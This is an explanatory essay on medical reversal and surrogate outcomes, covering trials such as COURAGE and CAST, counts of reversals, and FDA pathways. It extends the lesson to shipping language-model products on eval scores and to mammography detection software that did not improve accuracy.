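# Medical reversal as a warning about adopting AI on mechanism and surrogate evidence

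## What is medical reversal, and how common is it?

Medical reversal is the finding that a practice already in use is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. The finding usually comes from a randomised trial, often years after doctors adopted the practice. Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu, two American physicians, have counted such cases in leading medical journals since 2011, and in 2015 they published a book on them, *Ending Medical Reversal*. They argue that doctors adopt treatments too readily because there is a good explanation of why the treatments should work, or because some convenient measurement improves. AI tools and AI safety measures can be adopted on the same grounds, so medical reversals may be a warning for them too.

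Stenting for stable angina is a good first example. Stable angina is chest pain that comes on with exertion, when narrowed coronary arteries cannot carry enough blood to the heart muscle. In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a cardiologist can open the artery with a balloon and leave a small mesh tube, called a stent, to hold it open. American doctors performed more than a million stent procedures in 2004, and roughly 85% of PCI at the time was elective treatment of stable disease. A heart attack happens when blood stops flowing through a coronary artery, so it seemed clear that opening a narrow artery should prevent some heart attacks. This kind of reasoning is mechanistic evidence, which explains how an intervention should work but does not measure whether it does.

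*Optimal Medical Therapy with or without PCI for Stable Coronary Disease* (Boden, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2007) reported the COURAGE trial, which assigned 2,287 patients by chance either to PCI plus intensive drug treatment and lifestyle changes, or to the drugs and lifestyle changes alone. In a randomised trial like this one, the groups differ only by luck in everything except the treatment, so a difference in results too large for luck points to the treatment. The investigators planned the trial on the assumption that PCI would cut the three-year rate of death or heart attack from 21.0% to 16.4%. At 4.6 years the rate was 19.0% with PCI and 18.5% without.

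In COURAGE, stents reduced the average narrowing in treated arteries from 82% of the diameter to 1.9%, but survival did not improve. The width of an artery on an X-ray is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that doctors use in place of the outcome that matters because it is quicker or easier to obtain. Survival, symptoms and recovery are patient outcomes, which matter in themselves. Boden and colleagues suggested that survival did not improve because the fatty deposits that rupture and cause heart attacks tend to narrow the artery only slightly beforehand, while the tight narrowings that show up on an X-ray, which the stents opened, tend to be stable.

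One possible objection to trials like COURAGE is that they enrolled too few patients with a severe shortage of blood to the heart, who had the most to gain from stenting. Maron, Hochman and colleagues (2020), in *Initial Invasive or Conservative Strategy for Stable Coronary Disease*, addressed this with the ISCHEMIA trial, which recruited 5,179 patients whose stress tests showed a moderate or severe shortage. Half were assigned to an X-ray of the arteries, followed by stents or bypass surgery where feasible, and the other half began with drugs alone. Over a median of 3.2 years, 145 patients died in the first group and 144 in the second. On a broader count including heart attacks and some hospital admissions, the totals were 318 and 352, a difference that chance could explain. The trial was more a test of treatment strategy than of stents themselves, since about a quarter of the patients in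 the invasive group who had an artery opened or bypassed had surgery, and 21% of the drugs-first group eventually had one procedure or the other. The comparison also changed with the definition of a heart attack.

The reversal concerns only the claim that stents prevent death and heart attacks in patients with stable disease. The claim that they relieve pain still stands, at least for patients on little medication. In COURAGE, 66% of the PCI group were free of angina after a year, against 58% of the others, though by five years the gap had shrunk to 74% against 72%. A later trial, ORBITA-2, compared PCI with a sham procedure in patients taking little or no angina medication. The American College of Cardiology's *Objective Randomized Blinded Investigation With Optimal Medical Therapy of Angioplasty* (2023) reports a mean symptom score of 2.9 after PCI and 5.6 after the sham. The first ORBITA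 trial, in patients on full medication, had found no gain in exercise time, as the College's *ORBITA-2* (2024) notes.

Reversal differs from replacement, the ordinary form of progress, in which a better practice takes over from one that worked. The review *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* gives an example of replacement from heart attack care, where the clot-dissolving drug tenecteplase proved better than the older alteplase. Patients who had already received alteplase had still benefited from it, which cannot be said of patients who received a practice that was later reversed. Cifu told UChicago Medicine for *Forward motion* (2015) that a reversal happens "because the practice never worked" and that "we were wrong all along."

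### The counts

How often does this happen? Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010, 2,044 in all, and kept the 1,344 that concerned a medical practice. They then asked of each whether it tested a new practice or an established one, meaning one already in use outside research trials, and whether the practice beat its comparison. The answers give four types of result, plus a remainder that settled nothing. (The split of the inconclusive articles below comes from subtraction.)

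| | Better than the comparison | No better | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New practice | 756 (replacement) | 165 ("back to the drawing board") | 60 | 981 |
| Established practice | 138 (reaffirmation) | 146 (reversal) | 79 | 363 |

The review became famous for the result in the bottom row. When researchers tested practices doctors already used, they overturned slightly more of them than they confirmed.

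The medical blogger doctorrw (2013) objected that some of the 146 were merely cases of one randomised trial conflicting with another, which is common in medicine and may reflect only different designs or patients. A larger count six years later partly answered this objection. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) covered *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice. Of these, 1,373 tested something new, which leaves 1,644 tests of established practice, and 415 of those looked like reversals.

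For each of the 415, they searched for a systematic review, a study that pools the evidence from all the trials on a question. Reviews refuted 19, which they dropped, leaving 396. Of these, reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no review. The check is useful but limited. A review counted as confirmation only if it included the trial in question, so it was never fully independent of that trial, and the team did not grade the quality of the reviews. Counting only confirmed reversals leaves 209, or about 13% of the tests of established practice.

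Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, applied much the same method to three cancer journals and found 64 reversals. The practices had been in use for a median of nine years before the trial that reversed them, and one had been in use for fifty.

The percentages depend heavily on what one divides by:

| Count | Reversals | Share of all studies of a medical practice | Share of tests of established practice |
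|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one general journal | 146 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three general journals | 396 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
| Haslam and colleagues, three cancer journals | 64 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |

The 2019 figure is slightly higher than the 2013 one on the first measure and much lower on the second. The second better measures how established practices do when tested, since a trial of a new drug cannot reverse anything. On that measure, the rate fell from 40% to 24% when the search covered more journals and later years. The check against systematic reviews explains only about one percentage point of the drop. The rest presumably reflects the choice of journals and the many small judgements involved in coding a trial, which is a reason not to treat either number as a fixed rate for medicine.

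### Why 40% is not the share of medicine that is wrong

The 40% figure is a share of the 363 tests of established practice, and it drops to 11% when new practices are included in the denominator. Some sources have described it more broadly. The blog Why Evolution Is True, in *the fallacy of using observational study to guide medical treatment* (2021), wrote in its headline that about 40% of medical procedures and drugs aren't useful. UChicago Medicine, announcing the book, described the 40% as a share of articles on "new or recently adopted" practices.

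The headline reversal rate comes from a selected sample of practices. Steven Novella, a neurologist who edits the website Science-Based Medicine, notes that Prasad and colleagues reviewed published studies rather than medical practice, and that researchers test an established practice mainly when somebody already doubts it. Suppose that doctors use 1,000 practices and 100 of them are worthless. If researchers test 100 practices, and choose them well enough to include 40 of the worthless ones, the trials will show a reversal rate of 40% even though only 10% of all practices are worthless. These numbers are invented, but the published counts don't rule them out.

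Journals also select which trials to publish. Overturning an accepted practice is bigger news than confirming one, and all three general journals are among the most prestigious in medicine. Novella cites a study with another kind of denominator, 408 trials chosen for their relevance to primary care, of which 35, or 9%, amounted to reversals.

A third problem is that failing to show a benefit doesn't prove there is none. Herrera-Perez and colleagues coded a trial as negative if it missed its main goal, or if it measured something like survival and did not show a statistically significant advantage. A trial with too few patients can meet either criterion even when the treatment works. Many trials are smaller than COURAGE and ISCHEMIA, and even these two did not rule out a benefit. COURAGE ruled out, with 95% confidence, a relative reduction of more than 13% in death or heart attack, but not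 a smaller one. ISCHEMIA, with more than twice as many patients, left open a five-year benefit of up to 4.7 percentage points on its main outcome, and Maron and colleagues put the probability of a benefit above 3 points at about one in four.

Peer reviewers of the 2019 paper also suspected that its definition of "established" was too permissive and that some of the 396 practices had never been in wide use. Herrera-Perez and colleagues conceded that this was possible. They had required either a guideline or proof of use outside a trial, and such use could range from occasional to nearly universal. Each reversal counts equally, whether a few clinics tried the practice or millions of people received it.

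*Identifying Medical Reversals* (Bolder, 2019), a white paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that 20% of current clinical practice will ultimately turn out to be medical reversals. Bolder got this figure by multiplying the 40% by an estimate from the reference work *BMJ Clinical Evidence* that half of some 3,000 practices were of unknown effectiveness. She called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warned that the *New England Journal* may not be typical. But the calculation has other flaws that a better sample of journals would not fix. The 40% comes from practices that someone chose to test, and there is no reason to expect the same failure rate among practices for which the evidence is missing or unclear. The calculation also assumes that practices with known effects never get reversed, and it predicts trial results for practices that may never be tested.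 The true figure could be lower than 20% if researchers tend to test the practices most likely to fail, or higher if the worst practices are the ones that nobody dares or bothers to examine.

The same mistake can also lead to false reassurance. Haslam and colleagues took their 4% to suggest that most cancer practices in use are supported by evidence. But two thirds of the trials they counted tested new practices, and a low count of reversals among published trials cannot show that untested practices work. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014) make a more careful claim in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, that contradicted practices are less common than unproven ones. They cite an analysis of the Cochrane database of systematic reviews in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of interventions.

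The counts show only that hundreds of practices reached patients and later failed in a proper trial. Nobody knows how many other practices would fail if tested the same way.

### The book's explanation and its remedies

In *Ending Medical Reversal*, Prasad and Cifu trace the problem to how treatments are adopted. Doctors with suffering patients and limited evidence find it hard to refuse a promising therapy. Cifu told UChicago Medicine that they often have "only a good story", frequently from someone who stands to profit. Surrogate outcomes make such a story seem better supported than it is. An osteoporosis drug that raises bone density seems to be working, but patients benefit from denser bones only if they break fewer of them. In the most notorious case, drugs that calmed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack killed patients. Prasad and Cifu worry especially about screening, because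 a test that finds cancers without extending lives turns millions of healthy people into patients. They also blame drug and device makers, who sponsor many of the trials and seldom publish the failures, and regulators who set approval standards too low.

A randomised trial is not always enough to prevent a reversal. Bolder describes the bispectral index monitor, which converts brain activity into a score from 0 to 100 and so should warn an anaesthetist that a patient is waking during surgery. In a 2004 trial of 2,463 patients, it cut such awareness by 82% compared with "routine care", which the published report barely described. By mid-2007 about half of American operating rooms had one. Two later trials, with about 2,000 and 6,000 participants, compared it with a good alternative, measuring anaesthetic concentration, and neither found it superior. A hospital needs to know whether the monitor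 beats a good alternative before buying one, but the first trial had shown only that it beat an ill-defined routine.

The harm falls first on the patients, who bear the risks of a treatment, and often its cost, without the benefit. Reversals also weaken trust in medicine, since people who see their doctors reverse themselves have some reason to doubt the next recommendation.

Doctors often continue a practice after a trial contradicts it. In the month after COURAGE came out, American stenting fell by 13%, but by 2010, Prasad and Ioannidis report, it had returned to its earlier level. Defenders of a contradicted practice can attack the trial, look for a subgroup that benefits, or run a new study with an easier goal. The FAME 2 trial of 2012 found that PCI, guided by pressure measurements in the artery, reduced the need for later procedures. But by Prasad and Ioannidis's arithmetic, doctors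 placed ten stents to avert one later procedure, compared with twelve in COURAGE, and there was no difference in cardiac death, heart attack or stroke. Bolder notes that the alternative to a reversed practice is often an older treatment or nothing at all, so the financial incentives that spread a new treatment do not help to withdraw a failed one. One major Boston hospital was still using the brain monitor in about 53% of surgical patients in 2013 and 2014, after both negative trials.

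The book's remedies therefore focus on the stage before a practice is adopted. Prasad and Cifu want medical schools to teach students to judge clinical trials. They also want better research with fewer conflicts of interest, and an approval process that makes developers show that a product works before it spreads. Prasad and Ioannidis add measures for practices already in use. They propose that independent bodies should test unproven practices, starting with those that are most expensive and least supported by evidence. Anyone who wants to revive a contradicted practice should need evidence at least as rigorous as the trial that contradicted it, and insurers could restrict payment until that evidence exists.

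Their best example is another stent, the Wingspan, which props open narrowed arteries in the brain. In 2005 American regulators allowed it onto the market under a humanitarian exemption, based on one uncontrolled study that suggested it widened the artery. The same reasoning had been used for the coronary stent. In 2006 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, announced that it would pay for the procedure only in a randomised trial, and it kept to this despite pressure from the manufacturer. In the trial's results, published in 2011, 14.7% of patients with the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those on medical treatment. Because of the payment rule, only a few hundred Americans had received the device.

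The serious objection to raising the bar is that, had Wingspan worked, the same rule would have kept it from most patients for five years. Novella favours a higher bar but thinks the ideal rate of reversal is in the single digits, not zero, because a profession that never had to reverse itself would be withholding treatments that work. The right balance is an empirical question, and Prasad and Ioannidis suggest testing it by randomly assigning new drugs to fast or traditional approval and seeing which route leaves patients better off.

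## Why can a good mechanism and a good surrogate result mislead?

The heart drugs that killed patients had a convincing mechanism and a measurement that improved. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors then have extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Cardiologists thought this was because an extra beat could turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills unless someone delivers an electric shock. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing this would save lives.

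The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing that belief in 1987. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), it enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The investigators first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing among encainide, flecainide and moricizine. By March 1989, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727 went on to the randomised comparison of drug and placebo, so the surrogate outcome had already improved in every patient in that comparison.

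In April 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial because too many patients on the drugs had died. The final analysis, published in 1991, counted the deaths over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
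| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The totals, which also appear in NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study*, amount to 8.3% and 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs more than doubled the rate of fatal arrhythmia, which doctors had prescribed them to prevent.

Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor following patients on these drugs would have had little warning. A death would not have looked suspicious in someone who had recently had a heart attack. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths, and without a placebo group they might not have noticed them.

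### How the reasoning fails

In the simplest case, where effects add up, a treatment acts on survival as follows:

$$\text{effect on survival} = a \times b + c$$

Here $a$ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $b$ is how much changing the surrogate changes survival, and $c$ is the treatment's effect on survival by other routes. A study of the surrogate measures only $a$. A plausible mechanism is a reason to believe $b$ is above zero, but it rarely provides a measurement of $b$ and gives no information about $c$.

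If the surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome, $b$ is zero. The extra beats may have been mainly a sign of damaged heart muscle, which caused both the beats and the deaths. Suppressing the beats would then have done neither good nor harm, so encainide and flecainide almost certainly had some other effect that made $c$ negative. The review *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists other treatments that improved a surrogate and hurt patients. Fluoride raised bone density in people with osteoporosis, but they had more fractures. Hormone therapy after menopause improved blood fats but increased heart attacks.

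A mechanism can also be real but have too small an effect to matter. Suppose 4% of a group of patients die each year, and a drug completely removes a cause of one in twenty of those deaths. At best it saves one patient in 500 each year, and a side effect that kills one in 500 each year would cancel the benefit. Stents may prevent heart attacks, but too rarely for even a trial as large as COURAGE to detect.

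The final result does not always show which of these things went wrong. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that American regulators approved because it reduced visible plaque in the brain. It had no effect on patient outcomes, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Plaque may not cause the symptoms, or it may cause too few of them. The paper's example of a success is Jardiance, a diabetes drug that regulators approved because it lowered blood glucose. Two years later, a study found that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. The surrogate correctly predicted a benefit, but the drug could have prevented those deaths by some route other than lowering glucose.

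Sometimes the measurement of the surrogate is misleading. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, which Prasad co-wrote, discusses a trial of everolimus in advanced breast cancer. The drug delayed measured progression by 6.5 months, but the trial did not show that patients lived longer. One possible reason is that more patients left the drug group early because of side effects. If the frailest patients leave, those who remain will seem to be doing better than the group as a whole.

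### What makes a surrogate trustworthy?

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion. The surrogate must be related to the outcome, and once one knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received must add nothing to the prediction:

$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$$

$Y$ is the patient outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the treatment. In CAST, this condition would mean that patients with the same number of extra beats had the same risk of death whether they took a drug or a placebo. In the simple equation above, it requires $c$ to be zero.

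The criterion is hard to verify. Patients who have few extra beats on a drug may differ in other ways from patients who have few without one, so comparing them loses the protection of randomisation. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, consider Prentice's ideas important but say they have not led to convincing claims that any surrogate is valid.

Researchers can instead compare many trials, and ask whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most are also the ones that improve the outcome most. This property is trial-level surrogacy. The usual measure is the squared correlation between the two effects:

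$$R^2 = \frac{\Omega_{SY}^2}{\Omega_{SS}\,\Omega_{YY}}$$

Across treatments, $\Omega_{SS}$ is the variance of the true effect on the surrogate, $\Omega_{YY}$ is the variance of the true effect on the outcome, and $\Omega_{SY}$ is the covariance of the two effects, meaning how much they rise and fall together. For a straight-line prediction, an $R^2$ of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help. Squaring removes the sign of the covariance, so it is also necessary to check that the two effects move in the same direction.

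A marker can predict patients' survival very well even when a treatment's effect on the marker does not predict its effect on survival. Some women with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and doctors call it a complete response if no tumour remains at surgery. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which patients with a complete response had less than half the other patients' rate of relapse and similar events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Across the trials, however, a treatment's effect on complete response explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on these events ($R^2 = 0.03$).

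One explanation is that some tumours are less dangerous than others. Women who have them are more likely both to have a complete response and to stay well, even if neither causes the other. A drug could then raise the number of complete responses without changing anyone's long-term prospects. Another explanation is that doctors act on the surrogate. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to women who still have some tumour, and it works, those women may do as well as the women who had a complete response. The original treatments would then have similar long-term results.

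Defenders of complete response as a surrogate object that there were only 12 trials and that these compared very different treatments. That is a fair criticism of the 0.03 estimate, which has a confidence interval extending to 0.25. But as Buyse and colleagues point out, the criticism does not make the association among patients evidence about treatments.

Some surrogates predict the final outcome well. In eight trials with 21,480 patients, which tested drugs for early HER2-positive breast cancer, the effect on survival without a recurrence predicted the effect on overall survival with an $R^2$ of 0.85, after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. It takes about six years for 20% of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and about thirteen for 20% to die, so the surrogate could halve the wait for a result.

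A validated surrogate can later become unreliable. In advanced colorectal cancer, time to disease progression was an excellent surrogate for survival when doctors had few drugs to offer after progression, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 across ten trials. In a more recent analysis of 22 trials, the $R^2$ was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link such declines to the growing number of treatments available after progression. They also warn that a drug with a new mechanism may not follow the pattern of older drugs.

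### The same test applied to software

Companies that build products on language models have a similar problem. Before releasing a change, a team can run it on a set of test tasks and score the output, often using another model as the judge. This is fast and cheap. An A/B test, which randomly assigns real users to the old or new version, is slower but measures the outcome the company cares about. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses trial-level surrogacy to decide when a team can skip the A/B test, treating each product change as a trial.

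Teams usually check whether the judge agrees with human raters. This is not enough, because a judge may grade individual answers accurately even if improvements in its grades don't predict improvements for users. Schultzberg also proves that neither Prentice's criterion nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other. Prentice's criterion can hold exactly within every experiment even though the next change's effect on the surrogate is useless for predicting its effect on the outcome. This could happen if, for example, the surrogate's relation to the outcome varied from one change to another.

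His running example, with invented numbers, is a customer-support agent. The test score is the share of replies that a judge considers correct, and the real outcome is the share of customers whose problem stays solved for seven days without human help. Suppose that the true $R^2$ is 0.6. The team never sees the true effects, only estimates with random error, and this error weakens the observed relationship. For the test score, the true effects have a variance of 4 and the error adds 1, so 4/5 or 0.8 of the observed variance is real. For the A/B tests, both the true variance and the error variance are 0.09, so only 0.5 is real. The team would therefore observe

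$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

and might discard a fairly good surrogate. The remedy is to estimate the error variances and subtract them before calculating $R^2$.

Even with an $R^2$ of 0.6, the team can decide on few changes from the test score alone. If it accepts a 10% risk that a released change does no good or does harm, it can release changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points (14% of changes) and drop those that lower it by at least 3.02 (6%). The other 80% still need an A/B test.

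Schultzberg then tried the method on 183 real headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After correction for noise, $R^2$ was 0.023. Under the rule, a headline could skip a live experiment only if its rating improved by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 cases required one. This is weak evidence against offline tests in general, because clear headlines are not necessarily the ones people click on, and none of the experiments tested a change to a language-model product. The result still shows that the rule does not rely on a surrogate that is measured precisely but has little to do with the outcome.

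More test tasks reduce random error but do not correct a biased judge. In one of Schultzberg's calculations, the new version of a product is 2 points better than the old one, but the judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise its good answers, so the measured result is a loss of 0.25 points. Mixing different kinds of change can also make a useless surrogate look good. He constructs two groups in which the surrogate has an $R^2$ of zero, yet combining them gives an $R^2$ of 0.81.

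A company that releases changes on test scores alone stops collecting the data that would show when the scores have become misleading. Schultzberg recommends sending a random share of those changes to an A/B test anyway. The colorectal cancer example suggests that medicine needs the same precaution. If trials had stopped measuring survival when $R^2$ was 0.98, nobody could have discovered that the value had fallen to 0.46.

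### What mechanisms are good for

The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses CAST to argue that randomised trials are often a better guide to treatment than mechanistic evidence, especially when the body's mechanisms are complex and poorly understood. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, contrasts this with the philosopher Bennett Holman's reply that experts disagreed from the start about the theory that extra heartbeats trigger sudden death. Even Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory, thought that only a minority of patients needed treatment for extra beats. But according to Holman, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drug companies held a conference on what the trials should measure, industry-friendly speakers dominated it, and the chairman, who had company support, prevented critical discussion. The FDA accepted suppression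 of extra beats as the measure, and the companies then promoted the theory to doctors.

If Holman's history is right, marketing helped mislead doctors, and a more careful reading of the mechanism would have spared many patients the drugs. But that reading would not have shown that the drugs were lethal. Lown questioned which patients needed treatment, and it took a randomised trial to discover the deaths.

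Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, also philosophers, defend mechanisms more strongly. They hold that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both statistical evidence and evidence of a mechanism, since a correlation alone may have another explanation. CAST poses a problem for this view, because the investigators established that the drugs killed people but did not know how. A defender could answer that everyone knew the drugs acted on the heart's electrical system, so some mechanism was plausible even though the details were missing. But random assignment in a large trial already guards against most of the alternative explanations that evidence of a mechanism would help to exclude.

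Researchers still need mechanisms to decide what to test, in whom, and what to measure, and CAST itself tested a hypothesis that came from a mechanism. They also need some understanding of how a treatment works to judge whether a result applies to other patients. The first CAST report said it was unknown whether the findings extended beyond the kind of patients studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors nevertheless extended the warning against flecainide to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. Trial results can be overgeneralised too, and in this case patients may miss out on a useful drug.

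Surrogates require the same judgement. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, study whether an AI model's prediction of, for example, heart failure from an electrocardiogram could replace waiting to see whether patients develop it. Even an accurate prediction can do so only if the treatment works in a way that shows up on the electrocardiogram. Data without the final outcomes cannot confirm this, so researchers must either know it beforehand from an understanding of the mechanism or measure the final outcome in at least some patients.

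### Prasad's "plausible mechanism" pathway

Some very rare diseases have too few patients for a randomised trial. In November 2025 Prasad, then the FDA's chief medical and scientific officer, and Martin Makary, then its commissioner, proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such cases. AABB's *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* (2025) reports that their example was a newborn with carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 deficiency, a rare genetic disease, who received a gene-editing treatment made for him alone.

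Under the FDA's proposed plausible mechanism pathway, a mechanism is necessary but not sufficient. King & Spalding's *FDA Leaders Propose New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* explains that a developer would also have to show success in several consecutive patients, each with a different custom-made therapy. If the disease steadily gets worse, patients would have to improve consistently. If it comes and goes, they would need long periods of remission. This is sensible because such patients often improve for a while without treatment. Developers would also have to keep collecting evidence after approval, according to JD Supra's *FDA Leadership Outlines “Plausible Mechanism” Pathway for Bespoke Therapies*.

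In February 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on individualized gene therapies. According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), the developer must identify a specific abnormality with a clear connection to the disease, and the therapy must directly target the underlying cause. The guidance is not binding, and JD Supra's *New Frontier* notes that it leaves the legal standards for safety and effectiveness unchanged. Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* that the agency proposed another framework in October 2026, this one for therapies that treat different subsets of patients with the same disease.

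This hardly conflicts with *Ending Medical Reversal* for the cases in the draft guidance. The book objects to relying on a plausible explanation when a trial could check it, and here a randomised trial is not feasible. The explanation also has far fewer steps than the one about extra heartbeats, since a known genetic fault causes the disease and the therapy corrects it. Patients must also get better, not just their laboratory results. The treatment can still do unexpected harm, and a handful of patients would reveal only common or dramatic side effects.

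The original proposal was broader than the guidance. According to Mondaq's *FDA Leadership Outlines Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Bespoke Therapies*, it would prioritise rare and severe conditions but would also be open to common diseases with no proven alternative treatment. Lack of an alternative does not justify skipping a randomised trial when there are enough patients for one. The Wingspan stent, which reached the market on similar grounds, proved worse than medical treatment.

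Another FDA policy is harder to reconcile with Prasad's book. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that the FDA would by default require one adequate trial plus confirmatory evidence, even for common diseases (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). They wrote that "over-reliance on two trials no longer makes sense". According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the policy is likely to give more weight to study quality and biological plausibility. One large trial that measures survival can be better evidence than two small ones that measure a surrogate. But if a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, its chance of passing two independent trials is about 0.06%. To the extent that a plausible mechanism replaces the second trial, the policy relies on the kind of evidence Prasad warned against in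 the book, in diseases where a second trial is usually possible.

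## Have AI tools failed in the same way?

At least one AI tool probably has. American radiologists were already using detection software on most screening mammograms when a large study found that it did not make them more accurate. Two newer tools, one that finds polyps during colonoscopy and one that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenya, have improved surrogate outcomes, but nobody knows yet whether the tools make patients healthier.

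### Detection software for mammograms

Radiologists miss some breast cancers that are visible on mammograms. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* (Ribli, Horváth and colleagues, 2018) reports that reviewers can find 20% to 30% of diagnosed cancers on earlier mammograms that a radiologist had passed as normal. Computer-aided detection seemed an obvious remedy. The software marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist decided whether each one needed further tests. The surrogate outcome was the proportion of cancers the software marked on selected mammograms in the laboratory, which was high.

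The FDA approved computer-aided detection software for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare raised its payment for readings done with the software, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The evidence of benefit was still sparse and contradictory, so the payment probably explains much of the growth. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) gives these figures and puts the software's cost at over $400 million a year.

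Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 read without it. The radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain. With the software, they correctly cleared 91.6% of the women who did not have cancer, compared with 91.4% without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so inexperience with it does not explain them.

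False marks may help explain why the laboratory results did not carry over. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic view, the software would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women but also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to dismiss all of the false marks and still act on the one that showed the extra cancer. Radiologists may also pay less attention to areas that the software leaves unmarked.

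They may find it hard to judge what an alert means, too. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, gave 28 radiologists the error rates of hypothetical systems and asked how likely cancer was. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, and that a system flags 95% of them and 5% of the healthy women. A flagged woman's chance of having cancer is then

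$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.95}{0.005 \times 0.95 + 0.995 \times 0.05} \approx 8.7\%$$

Across all the combinations in the experiment, the radiologists' answers were on average 30 percentage points too high. The 28 radiologists saw no images and only three specialised in mammography, so this is only weak evidence of what happens in a clinic.

The main weakness of the 2015 study is that it did not randomly assign the software. Radiologists may have used it more often for difficult cases, and the two groups of women differed. About 83% of the mammograms read with the software came from white women, against 49% of those read without it. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for race, age and several other factors. They also separately analyzed 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software. These radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, though Lehman and colleagues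 advise caution about this subgroup. However, Ribli and colleagues cite a large British trial in which one radiologist with the software did about as well as two without it. The software might therefore be able to replace a second radiologist, even if it did not help American radiologists who were already using it.

This fits the definition of a medical reversal, since an established practice proved no better than doing without it, but the evidence is weaker than COURAGE's. The study also measured accuracy, not survival. Still, software that does not help radiologists find cancers is unlikely to save lives in some other way. As with stents, use continued, and Branch and colleagues note that by 2016 more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had such software.

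### The newer AI readers

The older programs relied on visual features that engineers had designed by hand. Newer ones learn from large collections of images which patterns indicate cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested one of these newer programs in a different role. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, but in the trial, the AI system's risk score for each image determined whether one or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas.

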